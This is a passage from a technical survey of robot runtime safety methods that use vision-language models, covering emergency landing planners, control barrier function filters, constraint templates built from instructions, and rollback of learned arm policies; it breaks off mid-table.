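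In the hardware test, the avoidance radius was 1.5 m for every failure mode, including fires and construction sites, and was centered on the hazard's current position. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.8 m during an average planning run, so they could already be outside the zone drawn around them when the drone gets its path. In a simple simulated example from Ganai and colleagues, FORTRESS reacts to a falling skydiver by planning again every ten steps and switching from landing on the ground to landing on a building, but it doesn't predict the skydiver's movement.

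*Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) plans an aircraft's emergency landing path around an intruding aircraft, without using a foundation model. The planner surrounds the intruder with a cylinder that grows with the uncertainty about its position, and it widens the landing aircraft's own path in the same way. The tests included one intruder that hovered and one that flew north at a constant speed. According to the paper, a suboptimal path may be preferable if the best one takes longer to compute.

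FORTRESS's costs also depend on the names that its object detector supplies. The text that FORTRESS embeds is a plain list of nearby objects, so if the detector reports "person" and "ladder" as separate items, the list doesn't show whether the person is on the ladder. An object that the detector doesn't report doesn't affect the costs.

Ghazanfari and Wei (2026), in *See&Say*, measured how much a detector can miss when it searches only for a fixed list of objects. They filmed front and back yards where a delivery drone might drop a package. A detector limited to ten categories, mostly people and vehicles, found 8% of the unsafe area. A check for flat ground, using estimated depth, found 62%. Their system combines both methods and adds a VLM, which looks at five frames and revises the detector's list of objects. It found 87% of the unsafe area.

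The VLM also classified the drop pad as safe or unsafe with 97.5% accuracy. A detector that received the names of all objects in the scene reached 91.6%. The detector raised an alarm only when an object overlapped the pad, so it missed the danger when people stood around the pad. These results come from only 120 frames of three scenes. Ghazanfari and Wei suggest running the VLM about every 15 seconds, which is too slow to respond to an emergency but could keep a detector's list of object names up to date beforehand.

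### Choosing a site from maps and aerial images

A drone with a failing motor may have to land somewhere its camera hasn't seen yet. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches aerial and satellite images for landing sites instead. A segmentation network first removes unsuitable land such as water and buildings. A VLM then inspects image patches 40 m across, and a final query ranks the remaining sites using map labels, the weather and the time of day. For example, a flat school playground is unsuitable on a weekday morning but might be acceptable at midnight.

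The models differed in how cautious they were. On aerial images of Potsdam, 97% of the sites that Claude Opus 4.6 approved were suitable, but it approved only 51% of the suitable ones. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro approved 77% of the suitable sites, but about one in six of the sites it approved was unsuitable. For an emergency landing, the more cautious model seems better as long as it approves at least one site within reach.

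Hua and colleagues used Doubao for the ranking test, which offered four sites per query. Doubao identified both the best and the worst site in 68% of the Potsdam queries, and it rejected the best site or approved the worst in 11%. Without the map labels, those figures were 40% and 28%, which means much of its success depended on place names.

A satellite image may be months old and can't show today's crowd, so the model has to infer how crowded a site is from the time and known events. Cloud models may also answer too slowly for an emergency. Hua and colleagues propose preparing a risk map of the region in advance, which the drone could look up immediately. The drone would still have to inspect the site on arrival.

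A conventional vision system could do that inspection. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) combines evidence about flatness, slope and obstacles over many frames, so the result doesn't depend on one noisy image. It also rejects any area smaller than the drone's minimum landing radius. In FORTRESS, the same rule would remove any goal Molmo marked that was too small for the drone.

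### Hazards that a person points out

Safe-Lang (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*) keeps the robot's destination and changes the areas it has to avoid. A person gives an instruction such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", and a vision-language detector called OWLv2 draws boxes around whatever matches the words. The software uses depth data to place those boxes on the floor plan, then adds them to the failure set, which contains all the states the robot must not enter.

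Like other safety filters, Safe-Lang's has to look ahead. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute a set that includes the failure set and every state from which even the best possible steering cannot guarantee avoiding it, assuming the worst disturbances within a fixed limit. The method assigns each state s a value V(s), which is negative inside this larger set. The filter lets the normal planner drive while V(s) is positive and takes over when V(s) falls to zero, choosing the action that raises V the fastest.

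Computing V from scratch would take too long while the robot is moving. Santos and colleagues start from the previous values, since a new spill on the floor mostly changes those near it. An update still took about 3 s in one test, long enough for the robot to travel about 3 m at its top simulated speed of 1 m/s.

Safe-Lang was tested in a simulated home gym, where the robot was told after 6, 9 or 12 s to avoid the exercise mat. When the instruction came at 9 s, a planner that knew about the mat but had no safety filter slowed down and failed to turn in time, while Safe-Lang went around the mat. At 12 s, Safe-Lang couldn't avoid the mat completely either, but it steered out of the area as fast as possible.

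The wording of the instruction also affects the size of the marked area. When the instruction named the "floormat and weights", the marked area was 0.83 times the true size. With the vaguer phrase "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the true size and covered most of the room. An area that large can block every route to the goal. On a real robot, avoiding a taped-off area took about 26 s, compared with about 18 s for a planner that drove straight through the tape.

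Unlike FORTRESS, Safe-Lang also needs someone nearby to notice the hazard and mention it early enough. But that person can point out things that no general list of dangers would include, such as an expensive rug.

### A model that redraws its own path

A VLM can also draw the path. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues trained a small VLM to mark ten waypoints on the camera image. The same model then receives the image with the path drawn on it and writes a short critique, for example that the path leads into a blocked entrance. It uses the critique to draw a better path, which a small network converts into metres. A critique of a specific path can include clues that a general description would miss, since a detour sign, for example, matters only if the robot was about to go that way.

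The team first trained the model on expert paths and on critiques written by Gemini. They then used reinforcement learning to reward final paths that people preferred and that stayed close to the expert's. In 24 trials with a Spot robot, the full system reached its goal 20 times. Without reinforcement learning, it succeeded 15 times, and a competing method that reasons once before it plans succeeded 11 times. A trial could still count as a success if humans intervened up to three times, and the full system needed about one intervention per mission.

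The robot's computer takes 1.66 s to generate a first path and 1.39 s to critique it, so generating, critiquing and revising a path takes about 4.7 s. The robot then follows the path to its last waypoint before it queries the model again, so the model can't respond any sooner to a hazard that appears along the way. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly static environments and left moving hazards to future work.

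Poor critiques caused 58% of the failures. In the rest, the planner didn't follow its instructions. Longer training made that problem worse, because the first path was often good enough and the model learned to ignore its critiques. The same model also produces both the path and the critique, so a misread sign can affect both. FORTRESS's costs are easier to inspect because each blocked location is labeled with a failure mode and a number.

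### When no safe route exists

If FORTRESS can't find a safe path to one goal, it tries the others, and then moves on to the next type of fallback, such as landing on the ground instead of a roof. It can record which hazards blocked each attempt, which would help an operator who takes over. In the CARLA tests, it failed only when every roof had something dangerous on it, and the system has no further step for that case.

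The drone could fly the path with the smallest positive Θ*, which the minimax formula already identifies. But the costs measure how closely a description resembles a failure mode, not how much harm would result, so a path with a cost of +0.02 for "Near Human" could be far more dangerous than one with +0.10 for "Loose Debris". Engineers would have to rank the failure modes by severity and decide in advance which ones the drone may ignore first.

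The drone can also stay where it is, as it did in two of six flights through a cluttered room when the software of Tayar and colleagues never found a goal that passed its checks. Waiting is a good response indoors with a charged battery, but hovering above a fire only postpones the decision. Safe-Lang's filter instead moves the robot out of the forbidden area by the quickest route, which works when the area is a rug but could be dangerous if the route leads past another hazard.

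Preventing the situation before the alarm would be better. AESOP's planner rules out any step that would put its last landing site out of reach, and it could in principle apply the same rule to the roofs that Molmo finds. The drone would then turn back or slow down as soon as only one safe roof remained within range. But AESOP's guarantee holds only if a landing site stays safe, so the drone would have to keep checking that roof and find another before somebody walked onto it.

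## Adjusting the safety limits of a running controller

FORTRESS and Safe-Lang change where a robot may go. A foundation model can instead keep the route and change how fast the controller may approach things along it. This change can take effect on the next control cycle. Most systems that work this way use a control barrier function (CBF), whose mathematics determines what the model can influence.

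### From a distance to a speed limit

Let d be the distance from the robot's center to an obstacle's center, and let R be the smallest distance that engineers allow. The function

h = d² − R²

is positive outside that distance, zero on the boundary and negative inside it. The robot stays safe as long as h never drops below zero.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the theory to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that the robot stays in the safe set if h never decreases on the boundary. That rule tells a controller nothing until the robot reaches the boundary. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which would stop a robot from approaching anything at all. The modern condition is less strict:

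dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. It lets h fall quickly while h is large, slowly when h is small, and not at all when h is zero. To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at or above zero. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt).

If h starts out positive, it stays positive.

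For a single obstacle that stands still, the condition amounts to a speed limit. A robot that approaches at speed v reduces d at the rate v, so dh/dt = −2dv. Substituting this into the condition gives

v ≤ α(d² − R²)/(2d).

With R = 1 m, the limits are:

| Distance d | Fastest approach with α = 1 | Fastest approach with α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.225 m/s |
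| 1.5 m | 0.42 m/s | 0.125 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the same in both columns because α changes the permitted approach speed but not the boundary of the safe set. A robot that starts 1.5 m from the obstacle and always approaches at the maximum permitted speed will be 1.03 m away after 3 seconds with α = 1, and after 10 seconds with α = 0.3. A lower α gives a person extra room only because the robot usually passes before it gets that close.

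To keep the robot farther away permanently, a designer has to raise R, which can put the robot outside the safe set. If R jumps from 1 m to 1.6 m while the robot is 1.5 m away, h becomes −0.31. With α = 1, the condition then requires the robot to back away at 0.10 m/s or more. Ames and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method because the same rule that keeps a robot in the safe set also brings it back after noise or a modeling error pushes it out.

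### Changing the command as little as possible

The filter applies this condition to whatever command the normal controller proposes. For a robot whose command u is a velocity, it solves

minimize ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to 2(p − c)·u ≥ −αh,

where u_nom is the proposed velocity, p is the robot's position and c is the obstacle's center. This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimization with a squared cost and linear constraints, which a computer can solve in milliseconds or less. An early demonstration, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), applied it to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

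With one obstacle and no limits on the command, the filter passes u_nom on unchanged if it meets the constraint. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough velocity directly away from the obstacle to meet it. Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the obstacle and its controller commands 0.4 m/s toward it and 0.3 m/s sideways. With α = 1, the limit on speed toward the obstacle is 0.42 m/s, so the command doesn't change. With α = 0.3, the filter cuts the speed toward the obstacle to 0.125 m/s and keeps the sideways speed, so the robot's path bends around the obstacle.

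If the controller commands motion straight at the obstacle, the filter has no sideways motion to keep, and the robot slows to a halt in front of the obstacle. The filter doesn't plan detours, so another component has to.

### AlphaAdj: a caution score that sets α

A person and a cardboard box of the same size produce the same h, so a purely geometric filter treats them alike. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) introduces AlphaAdj, which lowers α when a VLM judges that the scene calls for more caution. The VLM, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, receives only the camera image and a question about how strongly, from 0 to 1, the robot should yield to what it sees.

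To save time, AlphaAdj never waits for a written answer. Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a probability for every possible token. AlphaAdj fixes the beginning of the answer so that the next token is a digit, then reads the probability P(k) of each digit k from 0 to 9 and computes the average:

s = (1/10) · Σ k·P(k) / Σ P(k).

If the model gives a 40% probability to the digit 4 and 60% to 6, the caution score is 0.52. Computing the score takes a single pass through the model.

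The controller runs 60 times a second and sends an image to the VLM every fifth step. It keeps running with the latest score it has until the VLM replies, which takes 0.158 s on average. The robot's top speed is 0.5 m/s, so it moves at most 8 cm in that time.

When the robot steers around a person, its camera can turn away from them, and the next image might show an empty corridor. AlphaAdj therefore keeps the score for as long as the same obstacle has the smallest h and remains ahead of the robot. It discards any score more than 1.8 s old. The score describes the whole image, but the software assigns it to the most pressing obstacle, so a person in the background could make the robot overly careful around a box.

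A cap based on geometry and speed limits the effect of a wrong score. With q as the clearance divided by 1.5 m (at most 1) and v as the forward speed in m/s,

cap = (0.20 + 0.40q²)/(1 + v/0.5),

which the software keeps between 0.20 and 0.60. The score can only lower α from the cap, down to a minimum of 0.10. At full speed with plenty of clearance, the cap is 0.30. The box in the tests had a score of 0.357, which gives α ≈ 0.22, and the person had 0.513, which gives α ≈ 0.14, so the robot may approach the person about a third more slowly. If the VLM fails or overlooks the person, the robot drives as it would have without a VLM.

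### What the extra clearance achieved

Chen and Chandra tested AlphaAdj mainly in simulation. They placed either a person or a harmless object of the same modeled size at the same spot. AlphaAdj left 1.546 m of clearance around the person and 1.141 m around the object. Each of the three baselines left the same clearance in both cases. The cap alone left 0.963 m, OA-CBF left 0.688 m, and PACBF left 1.052 m. OA-CBF and PACBF adjust their barrier settings from the robot's motion and surroundings but receive no images.

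AlphaAdj's path around the object was 1.4% longer than with the cap alone. A fixed, low α gave people similar room but made the path 5% longer. AlphaAdj's saving in distance is small, so engineers with a simple route might prefer the fixed setting, which needs no VLM.

The extra room also helped when the person moved. When a person crossed the robot's path at a steady speed, the cap alone led to collisions at all tested speeds from 0.7 to 0.9 m/s, while AlphaAdj avoided them up to 0.85 m/s. In a cluttered warehouse where a standing person suddenly started walking, all three baselines hit the person in every trial and AlphaAdj never did. Chen and Chandra chose this kind of case from a range of timings and speeds, so the result doesn't show how often AlphaAdj would prevent a collision in general.

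The evidence from physical tests is limited. In a controlled encounter, a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, slowed its approach and steered around a person. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or any measured clearance.

The score is also only a rough guide to danger. A hospital bed scored 0.553, higher than a person. That may be sensible for deciding when to yield, but it doesn't rank the two by possible harm. In five matched pairs of images, the average gap between the scores for people and objects was 0.80 with GPT-5.6 and 0.14 with Qwen, but GPT-5.6 was too slow for the robot to use while driving.

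### AEGIS: adding a constraint for a named object

A VLM can also decide which objects should have a constraint, which matters for robot arms because they have to touch some objects and avoid others. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added such a filter, called AEGIS, to the VLA π₀.₅ without retraining it.

The VLM uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of 3D points. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the cloud and represents the gripper as a second ellipsoid. Here h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, measured using a plane that separates them. At each step, the QP adjusts the VLA's action just enough to satisfy the barrier condition. This takes 0.356 ms, less than 2%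 of the control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 1,600 episodes with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. With the arm free to move and rotate, the share of collision-free episodes rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, probably because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into its own path. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

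Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both, but the arm hit something in 31% of episodes. They attribute these collisions to the steps before the QP. Sometimes the VLM named the wrong object or the detector put it in the wrong place. To remove noise, the software also discards the 20% of points farthest from the center of the point cloud, which can cut off part of the real object. The forearm was also unprotected, because the robot's only ellipsoid was around the gripper.

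Even a successful correction by the filter may lift the arm to a height that was rare in the VLA's training data, where the VLA behaves erratically and can't get back to the task. This is one argument for backing up along a path the arm has already travelled.

Hu and colleagues also ran two tasks on a real arm, where the VLA alone hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them. However, the researchers present these runs as videos, without success rates.

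### Turning instructions into constraint templates

People often want limits that a list of obstacles would not include, such as "move slowly on the carpet". *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses GPT-4o to translate each instruction into a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. A person can check the completed template before the robot moves.

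Other software then finds the object in the camera images and marks it on a floor map. An instruction to avoid something becomes a required distance, and one to slow down becomes a speed limit. For a vague instruction such as "be extra careful near stairs", the robot can comply by either keeping its distance or slowing down.

The filter that enforces these rules is a form of MPC. It samples 50 command sequences, simulates each and scores it by its least safe moment. If the normal command would leave too little margin, the filter replaces it with the safest sequence. A second version looks for a safe command close to the normal one and limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, much as a CBF does. This version produced smoother speeds but took 10 ms per step, compared with 2 ms for the first. Because the method relies on random samples over a short horizon, Feng and colleagues don't claim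 a formal guarantee of lasting safety.

They tested the system in simulated homes and gardens, with five runs per instruction:

| Type of instruction | Example | Runs | Instruction respected | Respected by a filter that avoids only collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone | Avoid the swimming pool | 20 | 100% | 25% |
| Spatial relation | Don't go beneath the table | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| Buffer | Keep 0.25 m from cars | 10 | 100% | 0% |
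| Pace | Move slowly on the carpet | 30 | 93% | 17% |
| Combination | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 15 | 93% | 33% |
| Vague intent | Be extra careful near stairs | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The robot reached its goal less often than it obeyed the instructions. It did both in 92% of runs when the instructions used spatial relations, but in only 60% when they were vague. With vague instructions, it often ran out of time because the forbidden area was too large or the filter kept overriding the planner. The tests assumed perfect position data and noise-free cameras.

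In a separate test of the translation step, GPT-4o produced a correct template in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Asking is the right response to an unclear rule, but it only helps if someone is there to answer. In a cluttered office, a real TurtleBot running the system obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk, whereas with the collision-only filter it took the shortcut under the desk.

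### Learning the filter itself

Templates and ellipsoids work when software can express a rule as a distance or a speed. A rule like "don't spill the coffee" is much harder to write as a formula. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) replaces the formula with a trained neural network. The network receives internal features that π₀.₅ computes from the camera images and the written rule. It estimates how safe the future would be if the robot took the proposed action and acted as safely as possible afterwards. This estimate is a learned version of the Hamilton-Jacobi value in Safe-Lang. Engineers call this method a latent safety filter because it uses a model's internal features instead of measured positions.

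If the estimate is too low, the filter samples alternative actions and picks the one closest to the original whose estimate is high enough. In a simulated task where the robot had to move a block without touching named objects, the share of episodes with collisions fell from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the robot removed about 6% of the dirt instead of 62%.

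The filter responded to the rule's wording. The robot touched the object it was heading for in 74% of runs when the rule didn't mention that object, and in 26% when the rule said to avoid it. With objects that were new to the filter, the figures were 60% and 52%, so most of the difference disappeared.

These experiments still used distances to define failure during training. Tabbara and colleagues had hoped to let a VLM judge failures instead, which would allow the method to handle rules about spills or unstable stacks. They tested eleven VLMs on 250 images of failures and 250 safe images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 56% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognized 86%, but it also reported a failure in 64% of the safe images.

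### Keeping up with a moving hazard

AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start of a task. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow VLM query by using information from inside the VLA. Transformers contain many attention heads, components that weight some parts of the input more than others. Park and colleagues found one head in π₀.₅ that consistently focuses on the object the arm is about to reach for. Their filter reads this head at every step, which takes 0.8 ms, and treats every other object as an obstacle. If the head doesn't clearly favor one object, the filter treats all objects as obstacles.

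A small vision model tracks the objects, and the whole filter takes 49 ms of a 50 ms control cycle. This approach doesn't require a list of hazards, but it doesn't assess danger either. If the instruction is to pick up a knife by the blade, the filter removes the knife's constraint because the knife is the target.

For comparison, Park and colleagues built a filter that knew the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. Averaged over their four groups of tasks, this filter had collisions in 21% of episodes when obstacles stood still, compared with 27% for the attention-based filter. When the obstacles moved, its collision rate rose to 71%, close to the 76% with no filter, while the attention-based filter's rate stayed at 27%.

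*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS to the rest of the arm. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds one constraint to the QP. A VLM still identifies the hazard at the start, and the software then follows it with optical flow, which tracks how small patches of the image shift between frames. An update takes about 3 ms and runs every fifth control step.

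Across six simulated conditions, the collision rate fell from 66% to 27%, compared with 36% for AEGIS. Moving the hazard by more than a millimetre counted as a collision. Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested each addition separately. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced the collision rate with stationary hazards from 31% to 25%. Following a hazard as it moved 30 cm away reduced the rate from 30% to 22%. Even with perfect knowledge of the hazard's shape and motion, the rate was 18%, so better perception alone would not prevent all collisions.

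When a person carried the hazard across the path of a small physical arm, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it.

The table compares the arm filters. The tasks and definitions of a collision differ, so it can't be used to rank them.

| Filter | What the foundation model contributes | Hazards | Collisions without → with filter | Task success without → with filter |
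|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, Hu and colleagues | A VLM names one obstacle | Stationary | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% |
| Learned filter, Tabbara and colleagues | VLA features link the scene to a written rule | Stationary | 76% → 46% | 100% → 40% |
| Attention-guided filter, Park and colleagues | The VLA's attention shows which object to leave out | Moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Whole-arm filter, Agarwal and Raghunathan | A VLM names one hazard | Mostly moving | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% |

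The AEGIS result is the best supported, because Agarwal and Raghunathan ran its code on the same benchmark with a different VLM and also measured collisions in 31% of episodes.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof that h stays positive covers only the obstacles and dynamics that the filter is given. If the VLM or the detector misses an object, the QP has no constraint for it, so the robot can drive into the object while satisfying every constraint, however well the QP is designed.

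The speed limit above also assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. A drone or car controls its acceleration, so engineers apply the barrier condition twice, once to limit speed and once to limit how the speed changes. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, proves that this version keeps a drone clear of known, stationary obstacles if the drone starts within the speed limit and the QP always has a solution. In his simulations, the filter kept the required clearance with at most a millimetre to spare, so any error in the drone's position would have used up part of the safety margin.

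The condition on starting speed matters when a VLM changes α during an approach. Suppose a drone flies at 2.5 m/s toward an obstacle 10 m away, with R = 5 m. With α = 1, the speed limit is 3.75 m/s. If the VLM lowers α to 0.3, the limit drops to 1.1 m/s, and braking at 3 m/s² takes the drone almost half a second to reach that speed. The proof doesn't cover the drone during that time. A designer could avoid this by lowering α gradually.

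A moving hazard adds a term to the condition, as Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, set out. If a person walks toward the robot at speed w, the distance shrinks at v + w, so

v ≤ α(d² − R²)/(2d) − w.

At 1.5 m with α = 0.3 and a person approaching at 0.4 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.275 m/s or faster. AlphaAdj's condition leaves out the person's speed, w, so it would allow the robot to move forward at 0.125 m/s while the gap closed at more than four times the intended limit. Its extra clearance partly compensates for this, but without a guarantee. If the person walked at 1.4 m/s, the robot would have to retreat at almost 1.3 m/s. Its top speed is 0.5 m/s, so no value of α can prevent a collision if the person keeps walking straight at it.

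Filters for moving obstacles assume a maximum obstacle speed. *SC3BF* (Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu, 2026) proves that a car-like robot always has a safe command against one obstacle that stays below such a speed. With many obstacles, the constraints can conflict. In simulations, the robot reached its goal in 92% of runs with 20 moving obstacles and 27% of runs with 100. The failures included collisions, timeouts and runs in which no command met all the constraints.

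A robot that controls its velocity directly among stationary obstacles can always satisfy all its constraints at once by standing still, as *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) points out. A robot with limited acceleration can't stop instantly. According to *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025), it can be safe with respect to each of two nearby obstacles considered separately, yet have no command that is safe for both.

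Designers then have to decide what the robot does when the QP has no solution. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) softens the constraints, so the filter still returns a command, but that command may violate some constraints. The filter by Park and colleagues triggers an emergency stop, which is reasonable for an arm unless the hazard is moving toward it. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the VLA's original command and records the event, which leaves the arm unprotected when the constraints are hardest to meet.

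## Backing up and rerunning a learned robot policy

When a robot arm gets into a position its vision-language-action model (VLA) can't handle, the robot can move the arm back to an earlier position, where the VLA was still working well, and run the VLA again. The VLA doesn't change, so this helps only if it produces different actions the second time.

### Why a second attempt can succeed

Many VLAs choose their actions partly at random. π₀ and π₀.₅ start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements. π₀-FAST generates its movements as tokens, much as a language model generates words. Given the same image and instruction, such a model may reach for a cup from the left on one attempt and from the right on the next.

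If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time would reach 84% with two attempts and 94% with three.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a failed one changes the starting point of the next. Landeg and Tambe point out in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) that robot training data comes mostly from successful demonstrations, so it contains few examples of what to do after dropping an object or knocking something over. A VLA's own mistake can therefore put it in an out-of-distribution state. In their simulations, doubling the time allowed for three VLAs raised success on long tasks by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

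Sampling again from the same position can also fail because the robot is physically stuck. If the gripper is wedged behind a drawer handle, most of the movements the VLA generates will press against the handle, so the arm has to back out before the VLA samples again.

### How SafeLoop backs up

SafeLoop, the system by Lou and colleagues, runs alongside an unchanged VLA. Its risk predictor covers two kinds of hazard. In a body hazard, the arm collides with something, gets stuck or moves out of control. In an object hazard, it drops or topples an object, or disturbs one that isn't part of the task. For each kind, the predictor outputs a probability and a scaled time to hazard,

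Δ = min(t* − t, τ)/τ,

where t is the current step, t* is the step at which the hazard begins and τ is the number of steps the predictor looks ahead. If τ were 40 steps and the arm were about to drop a cup in 10 steps, the correct value of Δ would be 0.25.

The predictor is a small network attached to a 3-billion-parameter VLM. It receives the last three camera frames, the arm's joint positions, the instruction and the action the VLA has just proposed. The risk estimate for the same scene can therefore change if the VLA proposes a different movement.

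About once a second, another small network, the decider, reads the recent risk estimates and joint positions. It can let the VLA continue, record the current joint positions as a checkpoint, or roll back. Lou and colleagues trained the decider in simulation with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finishing the task and penalizing it for hazards and unnecessary interventions. Early in training, it also imitated a simple rule based on fixed risk thresholds.

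To roll back, the software picks the checkpoint with the lowest predicted risk, excluding very recent ones. It plans a path to the joint positions saved in that checkpoint and checks the path for collisions. If it finds no valid checkpoint or path, it rejects the rollback. Otherwise, the arm moves back, and the VLA receives a new camera image and samples a new action. The software judges a checkpoint's safety only by its predicted risk, so a wrong estimate could send the arm back to a bad position.

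### What the rollbacks prevented

Lou and colleagues tested SafeLoop on 24 simulated tasks with 16 random seeds each, which gives 384 runs per method. These are the results with π₀:

| Safety method | Task success | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard | Hazards per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% | 1.21 |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0.22 |
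| Rollback with fixed risk thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 0.25 |
| New sample from the same position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% | 0.53 |
| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% | 0.25 |
| SAFE, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% | 0.24 |

Resampling in place prevented more than half of the object hazards but only a fifth of the body hazards. This fits the example of the wedged gripper, since a new sample can steer the arm around a cup it hasn't touched yet but often can't free an arm that is already stuck.

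Body hazards occurred in 17 runs with SAFE plus backtracking and 20 with SafeLoop, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap was wider for object hazards, which occurred in 38 runs with SAFE plus backtracking and 26 with SafeLoop. According to Lou and colleagues, SAFE's failure score often rose only after the arm had dropped the object, when backing up could no longer help.

SafeLoop prevented accidents but barely changed the success rate, because π₀ still failed at about 40% of its attempts for other reasons. Bad predictions can make a robot worse at its task. Success fell to 42.7% when the predictor received no camera images and to 43.7% when it received one frame instead of three. Needless rollbacks probably used up much of the time.

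The method also worked with other VLAs. Body hazards fell from 22.9% to 5.7% with OpenVLA-OFT and from 8.3% to 3.6% with π₀.₅.

Lou and colleagues ran three tasks on physical arms, 25 times each: folding a cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, while success stayed about the same. The team retrained the predictor on labelled images from the real robot but used the decider unchanged from simulation. With 25 runs, one accident changes a task's hazard rate by four percentage points, so the 78% is rough.

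### Retracing the arm's own path

Landeg and Tambe tested a simpler method, called Backtrack, which saves no checkpoints. It predicts failure from the VLA's internal features, as SAFE does. When the predicted probability of failure passes a high threshold, such as 0.97, the arm replays its recent movements in reverse, and then the VLA takes over again.

The software reverses the arm's actual movements rather than the VLA's commands, because the two can differ. If the VLA commanded the arm to move down 5 cm but a table blocked it, reversing the command would lift the arm 5 cm above its earlier position. The software also reverses the gripper's commands, so the gripper reopens if the arm backs up past the point where it grasped an object.

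On simulated multi-step tasks, Backtrack raised success from 61.0% to 68.4% for a small VLA called SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π₀-FAST, and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π₀.₅. Runs with and without Backtrack had the same doubled time limit, so extra time doesn't explain the gains. But if every failed SmolVLA run had been given one fresh attempt with the same 61% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 85%. Most of the remaining failures would probably need a different strategy or a repaired scene.

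Backing up can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Let S and F be the shares of runs that succeed and fail without help. If the controller rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS.

On one set of short tasks, π₀.₅ failed 0.8% of the time. Rescuing every failure would raise its success rate by 0.8 percentage points, and turning 1% of its successes into failures would lower it by 0.99 points. On the longer tasks, one setting with a lower threshold and retreats of up to 150 steps reduced π₀.₅'s success rate by 1.9 points.

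Landeg and Tambe worked only in simulation, so they could compare reversing the arm's movements with resetting it instantly to its earlier state, which is impossible with a real arm. On a second benchmark, reversing raised SmolVLA's success by 2.8 points, and the instant reset raised it by 5.7. Reversing takes time and returns the arm only near its earlier position. SafeLoop's simulated tests could also restore a saved state directly as a last resort, which may have slightly inflated its simulation results.

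### Retreating from a boundary or staying close to it

A robot can also back away from a hazard without returning to an earlier position. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) compares this kind of retreat with three other responses. A metal object can short-circuit a charged battery by bridging its two terminals. In the paper's simulation, a hazard occurred when the gripped object came within 20 mm of both terminals. Without a filter, this happened in 26.9% of OpenVLA runs.

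The filter predicts the object's position three control steps ahead and rejects commands that would bring the arm too close to it. It can then hold the arm still or retreat in the direction that gains the most clearance. The other two responses stay close to the VLA's command. Barrier projection adjusts the command slightly to satisfy a CBF-like condition. Sampled search tries alternative commands, starting with the one most like the original, and uses the first that passes the filter.

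This table gives the results when the filter rejected any approach to within 20 mm of both terminals:

| Response to a rejected command | Task success | Runs with a hazard | Steps overridden |
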